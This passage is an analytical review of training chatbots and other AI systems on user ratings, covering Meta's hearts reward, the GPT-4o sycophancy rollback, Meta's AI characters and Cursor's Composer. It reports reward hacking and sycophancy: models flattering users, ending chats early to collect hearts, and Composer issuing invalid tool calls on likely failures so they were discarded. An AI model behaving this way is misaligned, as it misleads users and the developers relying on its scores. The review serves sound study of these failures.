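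Google and Meta both reduced their five-point scales to two values, which discards any information in the size of the gaps between ratings. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that predicting whether users were satisfied or unsatisfied worked better in live tests than predicting the rating itself. They suspect this was partly because their live measure of satisfaction used the same two categories.

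### Users and observers rating a robot

A rating can also be one of several reasonable measures of success, with no obvious best choice. For *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small talking robot beside the floor map in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. It gave directions and chatted in one of six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

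The robot learned which style to use in three runs, each with its own definition of success. In the first, users rated the encounter from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as a success because earlier ratings had been so generous. In the other two, three of the researchers watched by video and voted on whether the encounter had met the run's criterion, which was a goodbye or thanks at the end in one run and a conversation of at least two turns in the other.

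The learning method, Thompson sampling, keeps an estimate of each style's success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. Before each encounter, it randomly draws a plausible rate for each style and uses the style with the highest draw. It therefore uses successful styles more often but still occasionally tries those with little data. The table gives each style's success rate and the number of times the robot used it.

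| Speaking style | Users rated it 6 or 7 | Ended with goodbye or thanks | At least two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 41% of 44 | 33% of 96 | 60% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 49% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25% of 8 |
| Normal, concise | 63% of 98 | 39% of 148 | 56% of 99 |
| Normal, detailed | 61% of 240 | 36% of 105 | 50% of 18 |
| Fast, concise | 38% of 16 | 39% of 114 | 44% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 56% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 60% of 117 |

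User ratings led the robot to speak at a normal speed, usually in detail. Observers' judgements led it toward concise answers when success meant a clean ending. When success meant a longer conversation, they led it toward speech that was either slow and concise or fast and detailed. Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success determines which style the robot learns.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the differences between the leading styles in each run could have been due to chance. The researchers also ran 450 encounters in which the robot used all six styles about equally, and these can be scored in all three ways. A fast style did best on every measure, with fast, concise speech leading on ratings (74%) and endings (50%) and fast, detailed speech leading on turns (76%). When the robot used fast, detailed speech, 47% of these encounters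 led to a goodbye or thanks, although that style had failed all eight times in the run that rewarded endings.

Most of the 450 encounters took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays, so the visitors may have wanted different things. Some of the differences between the three learning runs could also come from who was at the mall. Overall success rates were no higher with learning than with equal use of the six styles, though the difference in dates makes that comparison unreliable too.

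People who approached the robot alone also tended to rate it lower than people in groups did. This effect was barely statistically significant and was one of many the researchers tested, but if it is real, the ratings reflected more than the robot's answers.

### Why ratings failed on eBay and helped elsewhere

eBay's log was large for the time, while only a tiny share of interactions at Google and Kuaishou had a rating, so the number of ratings does not explain the difference. The large share of high scores does not explain it either, because Google had the same problem and both research teams gave rarer scores more weight. Disagreement between raters is also not enough to ruin training. In the follow-up by Kreutzer and colleagues with recruited raters, individual ratings were unreliable too, but averages over sixteen people still improved a translation system.

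The best explanation seems to be that the other ratings measured something closer to what the developers wanted. Viewers know best whether a video satisfied them, and their opinion of it is exactly what a recommender should learn. But when shoppers rate the translation of a product, their opinion of the product itself adds error to the rating. The recruited raters hadn't bought anything, so they had less reason to confuse the two.

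Recommenders also provide better comparisons because they show the same person many items and the same item to many people. This lets a model separate how generously a viewer rates from how good a video is. On eBay, each product title came with one translation, so the training data could not separate the quality of the translation from the appeal of the product.

No trial changed only one of these conditions, so their relative importance is uncertain. The recommenders also combined ratings with plentiful behavioural data, and Kuaishou's new version added network components as well as the survey. Li and colleagues checked the survey answers before training on them and found that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. But none of the recommender trials reports a version trained on shuffled answers, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

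## Deployed chatbots trained on user reactions

eBay's translation model learned almost nothing from star ratings, but training on user reactions changes chatbots quite easily. The change is not always in the direction the developer wants. The reaction is usually a thumb or a heart, which amounts to a rating on a two-point scale.

### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained the model on a million examples in which 10% of the replies had one.

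Every reply without a heart counted as a 0. Most of those zeros probably reflect no opinion, since someone who asks how long to boil an egg will usually use the answer without rating it.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly linked to users returning. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearted replies on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. People who like a chatbot may simply be more likely both to tap hearts and to return. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average share of hearted replies, and the biggest gain from training on hearts was 0.028 points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, that gain, taken at face value, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

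The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but even a pessimistic estimate of the correlation is about 0.8. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The other checks are needed because the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

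They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators' judgements. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps. The hearts reward gave lower scores to even proper refusals, because users seldom give them a heart, so the safety reward also had to offset this effect.

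Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in predicted hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

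The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this is much better evidence than most companies publish. The 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain because it comes from 97 extra hearts, and the significance test treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give several hearts.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores are on the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that the version without hearts would win about 56% of comparisons with the most heavily trained one.

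### What earned the extra hearts

Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length stayed within 2% of the original. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where people already gave them most often.

The model also began to end conversations. Users often close a chat by giving a heart, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. With the weight at 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, answering a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been got a higher predicted score than asking how the user was.

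Goodbyes alone can't explain much of the gain. About 2% more of the replies contained "bye", and if each of those became twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2%. Closing conversations early could matter more, because Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten messages produce ten hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the model cuts the conversations to eight messages and users still give ten hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%.

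Some of the lost helpfulness may be unrelated to what users like. Han and colleagues suggest that giving one reward more weight leaves less room to improve on the others. A fourth version trained on shuffled hearts, like the shuffled stars in the eBay trial, would have shown how much helpfulness the model loses to any competing reward.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also reinforced negative emotions and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout ran from April 24 to April 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which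 took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI already trained the model on a mixture of rewards, and it believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose the rewards add up, the penalty strength β is 0.1, and the main reward is 0.3 lower for a flattering answer than for a frank one. Training on the main reward alone divides the odds of flattery by 20. If the thumbs reward is 0.2 higher for the flattering answer, training on both divides the odds by 2.7. If it is 0.4 higher, training on both multiplies the odds by 2.7. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

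Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

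The live test was a weak check on this update. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up, so more of them would show that the training had worked, even if users were getting worse advice.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what the update contained, what its tests had measured and how the released model behaved, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. It calls the explanation an early assessment and says each of the changes "may have played a part". It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

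OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite than its later explanation. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that this had led to the overly supportive answers. Others have repeated the later explanation with more confidence than OpenAI expressed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, quotes the sentence about the weakened reward without the words "we believe".

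OpenAI could test whether the thumbs reward caused the problem by training the same update without it and comparing the two models on a test of sycophancy. It may already have had some of the models it needed, because it usually tests changes separately before combining them, and it says that each of these changes had looked beneficial. But those tests would not have revealed sycophancy any better than the final ones did. Neither statement reports a comparison with and without the thumbs reward, so the episode doesn't show how much of the change came from thumbs, only that a model trained partly on them became sycophantic and that users' reactions failed to reveal it in time.

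### Changes after the rollback

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later statement, it promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when live tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some models early.

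OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by training against sycophancy directly. According to the system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, it scored answers for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports "significant advances" in reducing sycophancy. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added evaluations of emotional reliance, which the company was researching in May but had not yet included in its release checks.

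User feedback still influenced the model's personality. A forum thread, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes an announcement that OpenAI was making GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal. This time the company also reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who started the thread was annoyed that answers had started to include "Great question!"

### Predicted thumbs in Meta's AI characters

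Meta also runs AI characters, which users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters. They aimed to increase engagement, and measured both its breadth (how regularly people use the characters over a week) and its depth (how much people use them if they use them at all).

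Nie and colleagues took their main reward from a model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. They also trained models to predict user reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, predictions of these two reactions agreed closely with the main reward model about which versions were better, and the scores generally rose from version 7 to version 12. Despite this agreement, the researchers concluded that four biases made the predictions unsuitable for use as a direct training reward.

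Delayed feedback is a problem when a character has to ask something before it can help. Suppose a user wants a bedtime story and the character asks how old the child is. The user answers, gets the story and gives it a thumbs-up. The question gets no rating, although it may have made the story better. A model trained on such data learns to prefer giving long, immediate answers over asking clarifying questions.

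Users also tend to react at the end of a chat, where replies often contain thanks and good wishes. The prediction model then learns to associate pleasantries with thumbs-up reactions. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with heart reactions, and Nie and colleagues link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs by task. If romantic role-play gets far more thumbs-up than image requests, a model can predict reactions fairly well from the task alone, regardless of the reply's quality. The remaining bias is carry-over from earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed the conversation so far may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and the prediction model learns to base its predictions on the user's mood instead of the latest answer.

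Some of these biases should do more damage than others. A task's usual thumbs rate and the user's mood up to that point mostly add the same amount to the score of every reply to a given prompt, which is harmless if training compares replies to the same conversation. They can still do harm if a reply changes what the task appears to be, for example by flirting with a user who only wanted to chat. Delayed feedback and goodbyes are worse because they favour some replies over others within the same conversation.

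Removing a bias from the reward may not keep it out of the model's replies. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the clearest failure after launch. The table shows how often the main reward model rated each version's replies above the previous version's, first on prompts from users and then on those from internal testers. The last two columns show changes in engagement measured in week-long live tests.

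| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and the worst results with users. Nie and colleagues think training pushed it toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They set a limit of 65% on future win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and say the later versions stayed within the limit.

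Their own figures show otherwise. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version, and version 11 also did well, at 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version in the table. But one failure is not enough to establish either rule.

The cause is also unclear. Nie and colleagues mention that version 12 overused emojis, but by one of their measures 16.7% of its replies contained them, compared with 20.2% for version 10. They cite the failure as a reason not to maximise predicted thumbs, yet the win rates in question come from the model trained on annotators' choices. They also don't say how much predicted thumbs contributed to version 12's reward. Each live test compared one complete version with another, so the results can show that version 12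 did worse but not why.

### Ranking candidates

Nie and colleagues kept using predicted thumbs ratings, but only to help choose training examples. A model writes several replies to each user prompt, and the scores determine which is best. If the best reply's reward is above a threshold, it joins the examples that the next version learns to imitate. The reinforcement learning that follows uses the main reward model instead.

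Picking the best of four candidates limits how far a misleading score can move the model, because it can make a reply at most four times as common as before, however high the reply scores. Direct training with a weak penalty allows far larger changes. If the model hardly ever says goodbye in the middle of a conversation, most prompts will produce no candidate that does, so the ranking can't select one.

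That protection disappears if a developer repeats the selection often enough. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four replies, but they repeated this over thousands of training steps, and the model learned to say goodbye. Meta rebuilds the AI characters' example set only once per version.

The threshold could also bring back one of the biases. If predicted thumbs-up ratings count toward passing, candidates from tasks where users give them freely will pass more often and make up more of the training data. Comparing candidates for the same prompt does not prevent this, because the threshold applies across prompts.

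### Code edits and other reactions

The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on how users respond to the model's work, producing a new version as often as every five hours. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in live tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The report gave no margins of error.

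Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a command to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor started counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits.

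Predicted thumbs had the opposite bias for Meta's characters, discouraging clarifying questions, because the two companies treated missing feedback differently. At Meta, a question that got no thumb looked like a poor reply, while at Cursor a question that produced no edit was a safe choice. Most replies get no reaction, so how a developer scores missing feedback can matter more than the reactions themselves.

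Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This argument is more convincing for code, which a user can run, than for personal advice. Many of the users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it.

Two papers from late 2026 use data from deployed assistants without making user reactions the reward. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a customer-support assistant writes several replies to the same real or simulated case, and training favours those that are correct, clear and supported by evidence. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tries to predict whether people were satisfied with AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries. It trains the predictor to judge whether a user's action was a good or bad sign, since misreading one can distort the whole prediction.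 A click on a source, for instance, might mean that the summary interested someone or that it failed to answer the question. The method does not train the summaries on these predictions.

### Observing a score and maximising it

A score that is informative when a developer only observes it can become misleading once training maximises it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial rater. The rater gives the top score to replies that reinforce the user's belief, even a false one, the middle score to neutral answers or polite corrections, and the bottom score to insults.

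Suppose a model talks to users who are wrong about something. It agrees with them 2% of the time, corrects them politely 88% of the time and insults them 10% of the time. Its average user score is 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second model also agrees 2% of the time, but it corrects users politely 97% of the time and insults them 1% of the time, and it averages about 0.51. The score ranks the two models correctly because they differ only in how often they are rude. Training the first model on the score with β = 0.1 nearly eliminates the insults and raises its average to 0.89, but the model then agrees with the false belief 77% of the time.

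The rater used the same rule throughout. In the first comparison, the models differed in ways that the score judged correctly. Training then favored whatever raised the score, and agreeing with users raised it more than being polite did. The correlation of 0.95 in Meta's work on hearts came from models that nobody had trained to get hearts, so it couldn't show what would happen once training favored the easiest way to get them.

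The deployments failed in different ways. In Meta's assistant, predicted hearts rose by 33% and real hearts by 28%, so the reward model still predicted hearts fairly well, but hearts had become a weaker sign of a useful conversation. In version 12 of the AI characters, the reward model's scores rose while engagement stalled or fell, so its predictions had failed. A live test can reveal this second failure because it shows how real users react, but it can't reveal the first if it counts only the reaction that the chatbot was trained to produce. An average can also hide harm to a few people, as it did with the simulated users who could be swayed.

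A developer therefore needs at least one measure that isn't used in training. OpenAI's sycophancy score could have been that measure for the GPT-4o update. For GPT-5, OpenAI used the score as a reward, and a model can learn to score well while still flattering people in ways the score doesn't capture. Checking for this requires a separate test, such as a review by expert testers who know what to look for.
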